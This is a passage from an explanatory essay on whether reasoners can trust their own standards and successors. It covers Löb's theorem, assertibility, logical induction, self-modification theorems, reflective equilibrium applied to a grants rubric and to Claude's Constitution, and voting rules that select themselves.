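Weaver's solution is to add a predicate, "assertible", to the language of T. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. One axiom, called capture, is that if A, then A is assertible. Another is that if A(n) is assertible for every n, then so is the statement that A(n) holds for every n. A further axiom is that the main axioms of the enlarged system are assertible. Weaver leaves out what he calls release, the converse of capture, which is that if A is assertible, then A.

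The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and its rule of inference derives only assertible statements from assertible ones, so every line of every proof is assertible. Suppose we allow M to act whenever it proves that A is assertible.

- If M proves that T proves A, it can conclude that A is assertible. This covers the assistant and the very long proof.
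- If M proves that T proves A(n) for every n, then A(n) is assertible for every n, and so is the general statement.
- If M proves that either A is true or T proves A, then A is assertible either way, by capture in one case and by the result about theorems in the other.

The system even proves that its own consistency is assertible. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system lacks release, the rule for inferring a statement from its assertibility, and so can't conclude that it is consistent.

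Adding release would make the system inconsistent. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by capture and also not assertible, so L is false. With release, every assertible statement is true. L is false, so it can't be assertible. But "L is not assertible" is equivalent to L, so L would be true as well as false. Weaver also cannot assume that every statement is either assertible or not, so he uses intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle.

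M can prove that its theorems are assertible, but this doesn't show that assertible statements are safe to act on, because all of Weaver's axioms for assertibility would still hold if every statement were assertible, including 0 = 1. Weaver argues for safety separately, by proving that if T is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical statement or that such a statement is assertible. This gives M's designers, rather than M itself, a good reason to let M act on assertibility, but they have to judge for themselves that T is sound.

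### Believing that your beliefs are true

Löb's theorem has a counterpart for belief. Logicians often model an ideally rational person as someone who believes everything she can prove, believes whatever follows from her beliefs, and, whenever she believes something, believes that she believes it. The last of these is called positive introspection. Suppose that a member of the grants committee is like this, and also believes that if she believes the rubric is good, then it is good. Now let L be the sentence "If I believe this sentence, then the rubric is good." She can reason as follows:

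1. Suppose I believe L. Then I also believe that I believe L, and from these two beliefs I will infer that the rubric is good. So I believe that the rubric is good.
2. If I believe that the rubric is good, it is good.
3. So if I believe L, the rubric is good.
4. But that is exactly L. I have now proved L, so I believe it.
5. Therefore the rubric is good.

She reached this conclusion without looking at the rubric. If she trusted all her beliefs in this way, she could use the same steps to prove that the rubric was useless.

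*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have this problem once they can express sentences like L. One of them is KD45, the usual logic of belief, which assumes that a person never believes a contradiction but not that her beliefs are true. Because her consistency is an axiom, she believes that she never believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem she then believes one.

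One way out is to exclude sentences like L, but Ahrenbach objects that people can understand them, and that game theorists already rely on self-reference when they define common knowledge. Another is to stop assuming that knowledge implies truth, which he thinks would need a serious philosophical defence. He proposes two systems with weaker axioms, which he calls "Löb-safe".

A logic of knowledge can be inconsistent even without positive introspection. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that a contradiction follows from just two assumptions, that we know whatever we can prove and that whatever we know is true. The contradiction comes from the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If I knew it, it would be true, so I wouldn't know it. Therefore I don't know it. But I have now proved the sentence, so I do know it. A logic that allows unrestricted self-reference has to weaken one of these assumptions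 as well. No real person believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so these results apply more directly to models of ideal reasoners than to us.

### Trust in degrees

Perhaps M should have asked how probable A is, given that T proves it. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests the principle that every statement a system proves has probability 1. A statement with probability 1 need not be true, just as a statement that is assertible in Weaver's sense need not be, so there is some hope of adding this principle to the system itself without contradicting Gödel.

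In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. They required that if the probability of A lies strictly between a and b, then the statement that it lies there has probability 1. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of D is less than 1/2". If D's probability were below 1/2, the statement that it is below 1/2 would have probability 1, and so would D, which is a contradiction. A probability above 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so D must have probability exactly 1/2. This is consistent because the principle makes it certain only that D's probability lies in a small range around 1/2, and leaves open whether it is just below 1/2.

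Christiano and colleagues proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies their principle, but Demski and colleagues point out that it isn't computationally feasible. Using probabilities doesn't avoid Tarski's theorem either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define a function that assigns probabilities to arithmetical statements according to whether they are true of the ordinary numbers, because we could then use that formula to define arithmetical truth.

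In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues dropped the requirement that probabilities be perfect. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements every day and revises them as it computes longer and as another program supplies it with proofs. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition, though it is far too slow to use.

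Their theorem on self-trust concerns what the inductor expects today about its own price on a later day. Let φₙ be the statement under consideration on day n, let f(n) be the later day, and let pₙ be some threshold, such as 0.9. Let Iₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is pₙ or less and 1 if it is more than pₙ + δₙ, where δₙ is a small positive number. In between, Iₙ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and write 𝔼ₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

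𝔼ₙ[φₙ × Iₙ] ≳ pₙ × 𝔼ₙ[Iₙ],

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem requires that a sufficiently fast program can generate the statements, thresholds and dates.

Suppose the inductor currently gives a probability of 0.4 to its later price for a statement being clearly above 0.9. It must also give a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the price being that high and the statement being true. So if it learned that it would later be more than 90% confident of the statement, it would now be about 90% confident or more. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying tickets on the statement today, on condition that the later price is high, and selling them when it is.

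*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limited-precision access to future beliefs. The threshold must be gradual because φₙ might be the statement "my price on day f(n) will be at most 0.9". If the price were even slightly above 0.9, φₙ would be false, so no inductor should trust a price just above the threshold. Iₙ gives almost no weight to such prices.

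This is a form of self-trust, and it covers conclusions the inductor reaches by induction as well as by proof. But it holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues note that the early prices can be almost anything. The inductor's trust in T is also limited. It becomes confident that T has no proof of a contradiction below a certain length, even if that length increases rapidly from day to day. But if T is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns to Con(T) does not converge to 1.

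### Agents with no reason to modify themselves

An agent that could rewrite its own code would face the successor problem even when it considered keeping that code unchanged. Several theorems state conditions under which it would have no reason to make a change. Hibbard proved in 2012, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates, that an agent won't modify itself if three conditions hold: it makes only changes that are strict improvements, the environment can affect it only through what it observes, and it has enough resources to calculate the value of every option exactly. The third condition removes most of the difficulty, because an agent that can already calculate the best action in every situation doesn't need to take anything on trust.

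*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that, under certain assumptions, designers don't need to penalize self-modification if the agent judges the future by its present utility function, which is its measure of how good outcomes are. One assumption is that neither the agent's utilities nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on whether it has modified itself.

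Some agents have reason to change themselves but may do it badly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who has read an agent's original code and uses it to predict whether the agent will pay. If the agent considers only what its actions will cause, it sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse, because the rewrite can't affect what the blackmailer has already read. It would rewrite itself to refuse only blackmailers who hadn't yet read its code, and would still pay those who had read the original.

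Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. For example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Paying is a loss once the coin has landed heads, but committing beforehand to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. An updateless agent pays even without having committed, so it doesn't need to modify itself in advance.

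In UDT 1.1, one version of the theory, the agent chooses a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation. If only its outward behaviour affects the results, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and so never has to trust a later decision.

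UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing if its choices differ. If it is more than 2/3 confident that its other choice is red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, so it may end up with only $5. It would do better if it were modified so that it had to press green.

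The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* states when a UDT 1.0 agent has no such incentive. For every observation o and every self-modifying action m,

E(u | the agent does m at o) ≤ max E(u | the agent does a at o),

where u is utility, E is the agent's expectation before it observes anything, and the maximum is over all actions a that don't modify the agent. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying itself is exactly as good as only pretending to, if the agent would have behaved in the modified way anyway.
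- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** If the agent leaves that other response to its own search for the best pair of actions, it expects to do at least as well as with the best pair it could name.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that its best response to one observation remains the best when it also responds well to another.
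- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will lead to.

The proof begins with fairness, which implies that the modification is worth as much as pretending to make it and then giving the response it would have forced. That combination can't be better than the best available pair of actions. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second choice to its own procedure. The last two assumptions imply that this will happen if it takes its best ordinary action now. So the modification has no advantage over that action, although the agent may be indifferent between them.

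This satisfies the Vingean principle in one respect, because the agent trusts its later choices without knowing what they are. But Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches" and say that faith in joint argmax comes close to violating the principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent doesn't derive this confidence from anything else, so the theorem assumes much of the trust we wanted it to explain. The theorem also doesn't assume that the agent's initial beliefs are sensible, so an agent with terrible beliefs could satisfy all five conditions.

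An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its own later choice by at most ε, no modification looks better than its best ordinary action by more than ε. The paper argues that a suitable learning agent's errors will average out to zero over time, given further conditions on how its choices interact.

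Even if this is correct, an average can tend to zero while the agent makes a large error on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That may not matter for errors it can undo, but on any of those days it might make a permanent change to itself. Similarly, Demski and colleagues expect some limits on self-modification to remain because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change, so it can't learn from experience how good the change is.

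### Acting without proof

A natural objection is that the Löbian obstacle concerns a kind of reasoner that doesn't exist. People act without waiting for proof. A mathematician cites published theorems without checking every line, and a foundation hires a new treasurer after reading her references. Neither needs □A → A for every A, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from thinking that a careful colleague is usually right.

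The objection is correct that Löb's theorem rules out only a certain kind of proof that a successor can be trusted. The theorem leaves open whether an agent can reasonably trust its successor on other grounds. But proof was desirable because even a small chance of error adds up over many handovers. If each program in a sequence is 99% likely to choose a sound successor, and the errors are independent, the chance that a hundred handovers all go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A treasurer's mistakes are also easier to correct than a program's, because the trustees can dismiss her.

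We also lack an exact account of good reasoning without proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) examines arguments that treat two things as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. For example, about one in every ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If we assume that x being prime tells us nothing about x + 2, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. For N = 1,000,000, this gives about 5,200 pairs. Known connections between x and x + 2 raise the estimate to about 6,900, and the true number is 8,169. The estimate is useful, and the same reasoning suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved.

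The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Until we notice this, the argument gives probability 1 to a false conclusion, because its probabilities don't allow for a connection we have overlooked. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good method for making such estimates should have, and know of no method that has them all. They expect that even with a good method, a valid new argument would sometimes make an estimate worse. In number theory we can correct the estimate when somebody points out the even numbers, but a program that has already handed over to its successor may be unable to correct its own.

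## Standards that survive reflection

An evaluator that examines its own standards and doesn't want to change them is reflectively consistent. Even a self-modifying agent with terrible beliefs can have this property. Many philosophers still think surviving scrutiny counts in a standard's favour, provided the scrutiny includes comparing the standard with particular cases and rival standards. They call the result reflective equilibrium.

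### Goodman and Rawls

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, to explain how we justify rules of inference. We justify an inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, and we justify the rule by showing that it yields inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we amend the rule if we can't accept the inference, and reject the inference if we are unwilling to amend the rule. Goodman admitted that this is circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous and that a rule needs no justification beyond its agreement with the inferences we accept.

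John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his version, we start from considered judgements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those people make when they are well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. We then look for general principles that account for these judgements, and revise the principles and the judgements until they agree.

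In narrow reflective equilibrium, we fit principles to our initial judgements and change only a few of the judgements. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares this to writing a grammar that describes how somebody already speaks. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires us to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's method matches Goodman's up to narrow equilibrium, but Rawls requires us to go further.

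### The rubric meets a clear case

Suppose the grants committee had only enough money last year to fund proposals that scored at least 16 out of 20. It rejected a proposal to repeat a small but influential trial of a back pain treatment with ten times as many patients. The proposal scored 5 each for feasibility, clarity and likely benefit, but 0 for originality, so it missed by a point. All five members are sure they should have funded it.

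The members have to change either the criterion or their judgement. The Encyclopedia.com article describes people making this choice case by case, based on what seems most likely to be correct after due consideration. The members reread the proposal and are as sure of their judgement as before, and none of them can explain why a study should lose marks for returning to an important question that nobody has settled. They redefine originality as how much a project would tell us that we don't already know. The trial now gets 4 for originality and 19 in total.

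Next, the members try the new criterion on other proposals. A plan to count every lamp post in the county would score 5, because nobody knows how many there are. They are certain they don't want to pay for this, so they add that the knowledge must matter to somebody. But the rubric already rewards that under likely benefit, so they may have to merge the two criteria.

At other times the members keep the rubric and revise their judgement. They remember a famous professor's proposal, which scored 9, as a great missed opportunity. When they reread it with his name covered, they can't work out what he planned to measure, and they conclude that his reputation had impressed them.

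There is no agreed formula for deciding what to revise. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) propose a formal model of the method and say that, despite its popularity, almost no one had tried to make it precise before.

To reach a wide equilibrium, the members would have to compare their rubric with quite different schemes, such as a lottery among all the competent proposals, and look at research on how well reviewers predict success. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, added an independence constraint that background theories must draw on something other than the judgements that already support the principles. The committee might defend its originality criterion with the theory that original work advances science. But the theory adds no support if the committee's only evidence for it is a list of grants it has always admired for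 their originality.

### Agreement without approval

Reflective equilibrium concerns whether an evaluator's principles and judgements agree, while reflective consistency concerns whether the evaluator wants to change them. Rawls pointed out that we may want to change our judgements once we see the principles behind them, even if the two fit perfectly. For example, the members of a review panel might discover that nearly all their favourite proposals came from people who write the way they do. A principle of favouring such people would fit their judgements, but both would embarrass them. The members would be in narrow reflective equilibrium without being reflectively consistent.

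A committee can also be reflectively consistent without being in equilibrium. It might keep a rubric that it knows undervalues repeat trials, because applicants need rules that don't change every year. Or it might never have compared the rubric with a case and have no wish to do so. Lewis's immodest methods are reflectively consistent in this sense, because they recommend themselves.

The gap is smaller in a wide equilibrium, because the members must also take their embarrassment into account. Baumberger and Brun (2021), in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, say philosophers usually distinguish the method's dynamic aspect, the process of adjustment, from its static aspect, the final agreement. A committee could reach agreement by never discussing a difficult proposal, so any credit the rubric earns must come largely from how the members reached their agreement.

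### From survival to justification

We can set out the case for trusting a standard that survives this process as an argument with four premises:

1. Our considered judgements have some credibility before we have justified them.
2. We have compared the standard with the relevant cases, rivals and arguments, and were willing to give it up.
3. It fits our judgements and background beliefs better than any of the rivals.
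4. If all this is true of a standard, we are justified in holding it.

Richard Brandt objected to the first premise, saying that nobody had given a reason to think that how strongly a person believes a moral claim corresponds to how credible it is. If it doesn't, making the claims agree might only produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath add that someone could be calm, informed and disinterested and still judge that we ought to kill people at random. We could exclude unreasonable judgements at the start, but most defenders of the method refuse because they also want to settle by reflection what counts as reasonable. They therefore face the same difficulty as the particularist, who starts from unsupported cases.

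There is also some evidence that reflection doesn't remove all the faults in our judgements. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' answers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of wide equilibrium can reply that psychology is one of our background theories, so once we learn about these effects we can allow for them. That is a good reply, but it took experiments, rather than reflection alone, to discover the effects.

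Nobody fully satisfies the second premise. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, and he compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals. So a standard that has survived reflection has at most survived the objections somebody thought of.

Even defenders of the method hesitate over the fourth premise. T. M. Scanlon accepts that a well-informed person might search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the principles she reaches. Rawls called the method "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts his partly psychological account with Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one. The difference matters because, if equilibrium describes our moral outlook, reaching it shows us what we are committed to, but we need a further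 argument to show that we ought to be committed to it.

A weaker premise, which is easier to defend, is that people who have resolved contradictions among their principles and considered alternatives usually have more credible views than people who have done neither. This premise justifies preferring a tested rubric to an untested one, but two badly chosen rubrics can both improve under testing.

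Defenders also argue that we have no alternative to the method, since any criticism we find convincing becomes another consideration for it to take into account. Peter Singer thought this made the method "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely agreed, but pointed out that the method does rule out deciding in advance that some class of judgements is justified on other grounds, or that some class of considered judgements should be left out. Still, if its users can turn every good objection into another application of the method, its survival of those objections is weak evidence in its favour.

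### The gambler's equilibrium

In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett challenged Goodman with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads a fair coin is more likely to land tails. Many people reason this way and accept the rule when they see it written down. Stich and Nisbett quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée, who taught that the longer a face of a die fails to appear, the closer it comes to being certain to appear. Coppée had presumably reflected on inference more than most people, and his rule agreed with his judgements about dice. If Goodman was right, the rule was justified for Coppée, which Stich and Nisbett thought was obviously false.

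Goodman's defenders could accept that Coppée was justified, just as someone with misleading evidence can be justified in a false belief. But Coppée had the same evidence from the dice as everyone else, and it wasn't misleading. He drew a bad conclusion from it.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that the mistakes people make in reasoning experiments are slips in applying their rules, not signs that the rules are bad. We can excuse a tired gambler's mistake as a slip, but it is hard to excuse a bad rule in a textbook that way.

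A more promising reply is that Coppée had reached only a narrow equilibrium. Suppose we show him the eight possible results of tossing a fair coin three times, which he agrees are equally likely. Two of them, HHH and HHT, begin with two heads, and one of those two ends in tails, so the chance of tails after two heads is 1/2. He has to give up either his rule or his belief that the eight results are equally likely. If he gives up the belief, we can ask him how earlier tosses could affect the next one, or toss the coin a few thousand times and count how often tails follows two heads.

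Most people would probably give up the rule at this point, but Stich later argued that nothing guarantees it. Someone with strange enough beliefs about coins could reconcile the rule with everything else they believe. We could say that this person hasn't reflected enough, but we would say so because we already know the rule is wrong. When we don't know the right answer, as with the rubric, we can't use it to tell whether someone has reflected enough.

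Stich and Nisbett proposed that we look to the equilibrium of experts instead. That helps with judgments about coins, but Coppée, a professor who wrote a logic textbook, would have counted as an expert, so we would need a standard for choosing experts. Paul Thagard suggested judging rules by how well they serve our goals. This also works for the gambler, who will lose money if he keeps paying more than even odds for tails. It works less well for the grants committee, whose members disagree about what the goals should be.

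### Examining a mind with the same mind

Coppée could examine his rule only with the mind that had accepted it. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that everyone is in this position. If pressed on why he expects the future to resemble the past, Yudkowsky eventually reasons in a circle. He expects it because doing so has usually worked, and because in a simple, orderly universe he can see why it would work and how brains could have evolved to notice the order. He could ask a computer program instead, but trusting the program would still be his own decision. He points out that we can't explain anything to a rock, and he doesn't expect anyone to find an argument that starts from nothing.

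Yudkowsky recommends examining an assumption with all the intelligence we have, even though that intelligence rests on the assumption, rather than declaring it off limits. If the assumption fails, he recommends changing it and then looking at everything again with the improved principles.

People who lose their religion show that it is possible to evaluate one's own standards without first adopting a neutral position. While they still believe, they notice that prayers go unanswered, including those of people who seem to deserve better, and that the story of creation doesn't make sense even on its own terms.

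Yudkowsky distinguishes this kind of loop from ordinary circular logic by asking how a belief could have come to be true. Suppose a sheet of paper reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". We can't learn the mass of helium by believing the paper, because nothing connects the paper with helium. Our brains are connected with the world, because natural selection would have eliminated animals that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before. We rely on induction to know this, but the inquiry can also give us reasons to doubt our brains. Yudkowsky notes that selection fitted them for life on the savanna, not for mathematics.

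He also considers the objection that most possible minds, if generated at random and left to reach agreement with themselves, would be wrong. He answers that natural selection didn't generate ours at random. This answer is reasonable for beliefs about food or falling rocks, where mistakes killed people. It is much less reassuring for beliefs about justice or research funding, because people could be badly wrong about either and still have many descendants.

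Yudkowsky gives no exact test for telling a good loop from a bad one. He thinks common sense can usually tell them apart, but admits that people with a bad loop will call it a good one. He also writes that "the point is not to be reflectively consistent", and expects people to become more consistent as a side effect of looking for their mistakes.

### Several stable outcomes

Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and disagree because they started with different beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, we draw nine balls from an urn without putting any back, and get three red and six white. Someone who started out believing that each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, with every value of that chance equally likely, gives the next ball a 4/11 probability of being red. Someone who started out believing the urn held ten balls of each colour says 7/11, because seven of the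 remaining eleven must be red. Further draws would help show who was right, but a committee that revises its standard by reflection may never get comparable evidence.

Suppose that the grants committee gives originality a weight w between 0 and 1 and divides the rest among the other criteria. Each year it puts past winners into many panels of three and asks each panel to vote on whether originality matters most. The next weight is the proportion of panels that vote yes. The current weight affects who wins, so let's say that each winner favours originality with probability w. All three members of a panel favour it with probability w³, and exactly two do with probability 3w²(1 − w). With enough panels, the new weight is therefore

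3w² − 2w³.

A weight reproduces itself if 3w² − 2w³ = w, which is true only for 0, 0.5 and 1. Elsewhere the committee moves away from 0.5 and towards one of the ends:

| Year | Starting from 0.45 | Starting from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A weight of 0.5 lasts only if nothing disturbs it. If an arithmetic error changes it to 0.51, the next revision makes it about 0.515, and later revisions move it further from 0.5. Errors near 0 or 1 shrink. A committee at 0 that accidentally uses 0.05 will be down to about 0.007 a year later.

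Both 0 and 1 survive reflection, so a committee that reaches either weight will see no reason to change it. Which one it reaches depends on whether it started below or above 0.5. A weight's stability under this procedure is no sign that the weight is good, since the procedure will almost certainly move the committee away from 0.5 even if that is the best weight.

Rawls accepted that even one person might have several possible equilibria, and that our initial judgements or the course of our reflection might decide which we reach. Scanlon recommends that people who reach different equilibria go back over their steps and look for a decision that one of them would now change. If they find none, he is willing to say that both views are equally justified. Our two committees would find that they had applied the same formula correctly every year. They could question only the original 0.45 or 0.55,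 which someone may have chosen with very little thought. Calling both outcomes justified seems too generous when such a small initial difference leads one committee to ignore originality and the other to reward only originality.

The starting weight stops affecting the outcome if enough of each revision comes from something that doesn't depend on w. Suppose a study of finished projects recommends a weight of 0.6, and the committee averages this with the panels' result each year. The new weight is then (3w² − 2w³)/2 + 0.3. The slope of 3w² − 2w³ is at most 1.5, so half of it is at most 0.75, and the gap between any two committees' weights shrinks by at least a quarter every year. Wherever they start, they end up at about 0.68. The philosopher Catherine Elgin similarly says that coherence in reflective equilibrium must rest on commitments with some independent motivation. But if the study was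 badly done, all the committees will end up at the same wrong weight.

### Approval that the standard produces

In the panel example, the weight affects who later votes on it. Something like this happens in real committees when former grant-holders become members. If they approve of the rubric, that may be because it is good, or because selection and training under it produced members who like it.

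This doesn't make their approval worthless. Everyone's standards have a cause, so if that discredited a standard, none would be left. As with the committee's self-check, the value of their approval depends on whether the same process would have led them to approve of a bad rubric. A member who disliked the rubric until she saw which projects succeeded has a better reason for approving of it than one who just got used to it.

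*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values that Anthropic, an AI company, wants its language model Claude to have. Anthropic trains Claude on the document and has Claude use it to produce training data and rank responses for training later versions. The company hopes that Claude will reach "a certain kind of reflective equilibrium" and endorse these values after careful reflection. It thinks this would be good for Claude, and that merely imposed values tend to be brittle. But Claude's endorsement is weak evidence that the values are right, because similar training could also produce approval of a flawed document. Anthropic asks current Claude models for comments on the document and wants to know if they disagree with it. A considered objection could be more informative than approval, because the training pushes Claude toward approval.

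## Committees that vote on their own voting rule

When the grants committee's panels voted on whether originality matters most, two votes out of three were enough for a yes. Majority voting is only one way to combine opinions into a decision, and members may disagree about which to use. If they vote on it, they also need a rule for counting those votes, and the most readily available one is the rule they already have. Economists have worked out when a committee voting this way would keep its existing rule.

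### From ranking projects to ranking rules

Suppose the committee can fund one more project and must choose among x, y, z and w. Three members rank them x, y, z, w, and the other two rank them y, z, w, x. Under plurality, the project with the most first places wins. Under the Borda rule, each member gives 4 points to her first choice, 3 to her second, 2 to her third and 1 to her last, and the project with the most points wins.

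| Project | First places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 14 |
| y | 2 | 17 |
| z | 0 | 12 |
| w | 0 | 7 |

Plurality picks x and Borda picks y. If the members know this and care only about which project gets the money, the three who prefer x to y want plurality, and the two who prefer y to x want Borda.

Suppose the committee uses the Borda rule to choose between the two rules. With only two options, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1. Plurality gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and Borda gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so plurality wins.

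This example comes from *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025), which also gives a set of rankings for which plurality selects Borda over itself. Two members put x first. The other three put x last and have three different favourites, y, z and w. All five rank y first or second. Plurality picks x, which has two first places while the others have one each. Borda picks y, which gets 16 points, while no other project gets more than 12. Three of the five members prefer y to x, so Borda wins a plurality vote between the two rules by three to two.

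Members are sometimes indifferent between two rules because both pick the same project. A rule passes if it picks itself under at least one way of breaking such ties. Koray and Slinko explain in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* that we can't demand more, because if everyone has the same favourite, many rules pick it, and the members could then rank those rules in any order.

A larger assumption is that the members care only about outcomes. Someone might object to a dictatorship even if she expected to benefit from it. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy on voters who judge rules entirely by their intrinsic value, and suggest a future theory might combine the two approaches.

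### Koray's theorem

A rule is universally self-selective if it can pick itself from any finite list of rival rules, whatever the members' rankings are. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that almost no rule is. His theorem has four conditions:

- There can be three or more options.
- Members may rank the options in any order, without ties.
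- The rule is neutral, which means that it ignores the options' names. This is what allows us to use a rule for choosing projects to choose rules as well. The rival rules must be neutral too.
- The rule is unanimous, which means that if everybody has the same first choice, that option wins.

Under these conditions, a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same member's first choice always wins.

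It is easier to see why other rules fail if we start with a case where they pass. Koray and Slinko imagine nineteen voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

Plurality picks d and Borda picks a. Plurality with a runoff between the top two picks c, which beats d by thirteen votes to six. The Condorcet rule, which picks an option that beats every other in two-way majority votes, picks b. Since each rule picks a different option, the voters rank the four rules exactly as they rank the four options. Each rule therefore picks itself when the voters use it to choose among the four rules.

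A rule can fail to select itself when the rules on the list don't cover all the options. When the committee chose between plurality and Borda, it was in effect choosing between x and y, with z and w removed. The Borda rule picks y from all four projects but x when only x and y remain, even though no member's preference between them has changed. For a rule to always select itself, removing losing options must never change its winner, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

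Few rules can meet this condition. Suppose three members rank three projects in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Whichever project a rule picks, a majority prefers another, which some rival rule would have picked. So any rule that follows the majority when there are only two options will reject itself here. Koray shows that a neutral, unanimous and universally self-selective rule must be a dictatorship. Such a rule would provide a way to rank the options collectively that satisfies the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, and Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies them.

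### Two rules at a time

Koray's test may seem unfair because it compares a rule with any finite list of rivals, whereas countries usually compare their present system with a single alternative. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* gives three examples. In 1918, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation over their existing majority system. In 1993, about 54% of New Zealand's voters chose to replace first-past-the-post, and in 2011, 67.9% of British voters chose to keep it.

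The paper proves that this makes no difference, because a neutral rule that picks itself in every two-way contest also picks itself from every longer list. Each of the failures above required only one rival rule, and dictatorships are still the only unanimous rules that pass the test.

We can do better by limiting the rankings that members might have. A strong Condorcet winner is an option that more than half the members prefer to each of the others. If there is always one, the Condorcet rule, which picks this winner, is the only self-selective rule that is neutral, unanimous and anonymous (treating all members alike). It is self-selective because any rule that disagrees with it picks an option that more than half the members like less, so those members prefer the Condorcet rule. Both five-member examples had a strong Condorcet winner, x in the first and y in the second, and each time the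 rule that didn't pick it also didn't select itself.

A committee can't guarantee that its members' preferences will never form a cycle, but with three members and three options, only 12 of the 6³ = 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. In the other 204, the Condorcet rule picks itself. By Koray's theorem, every acceptable rule will sometimes reject itself, but the theorem doesn't establish how often. Diss and Merlin (2010) study that question for a menu of Borda, plurality and antiplurality (which picks the option with the fewest last places). They derive the probability that at least one of these rules selects itself, assuming that all rankings are equally likely.

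### Why a dictatorship passes

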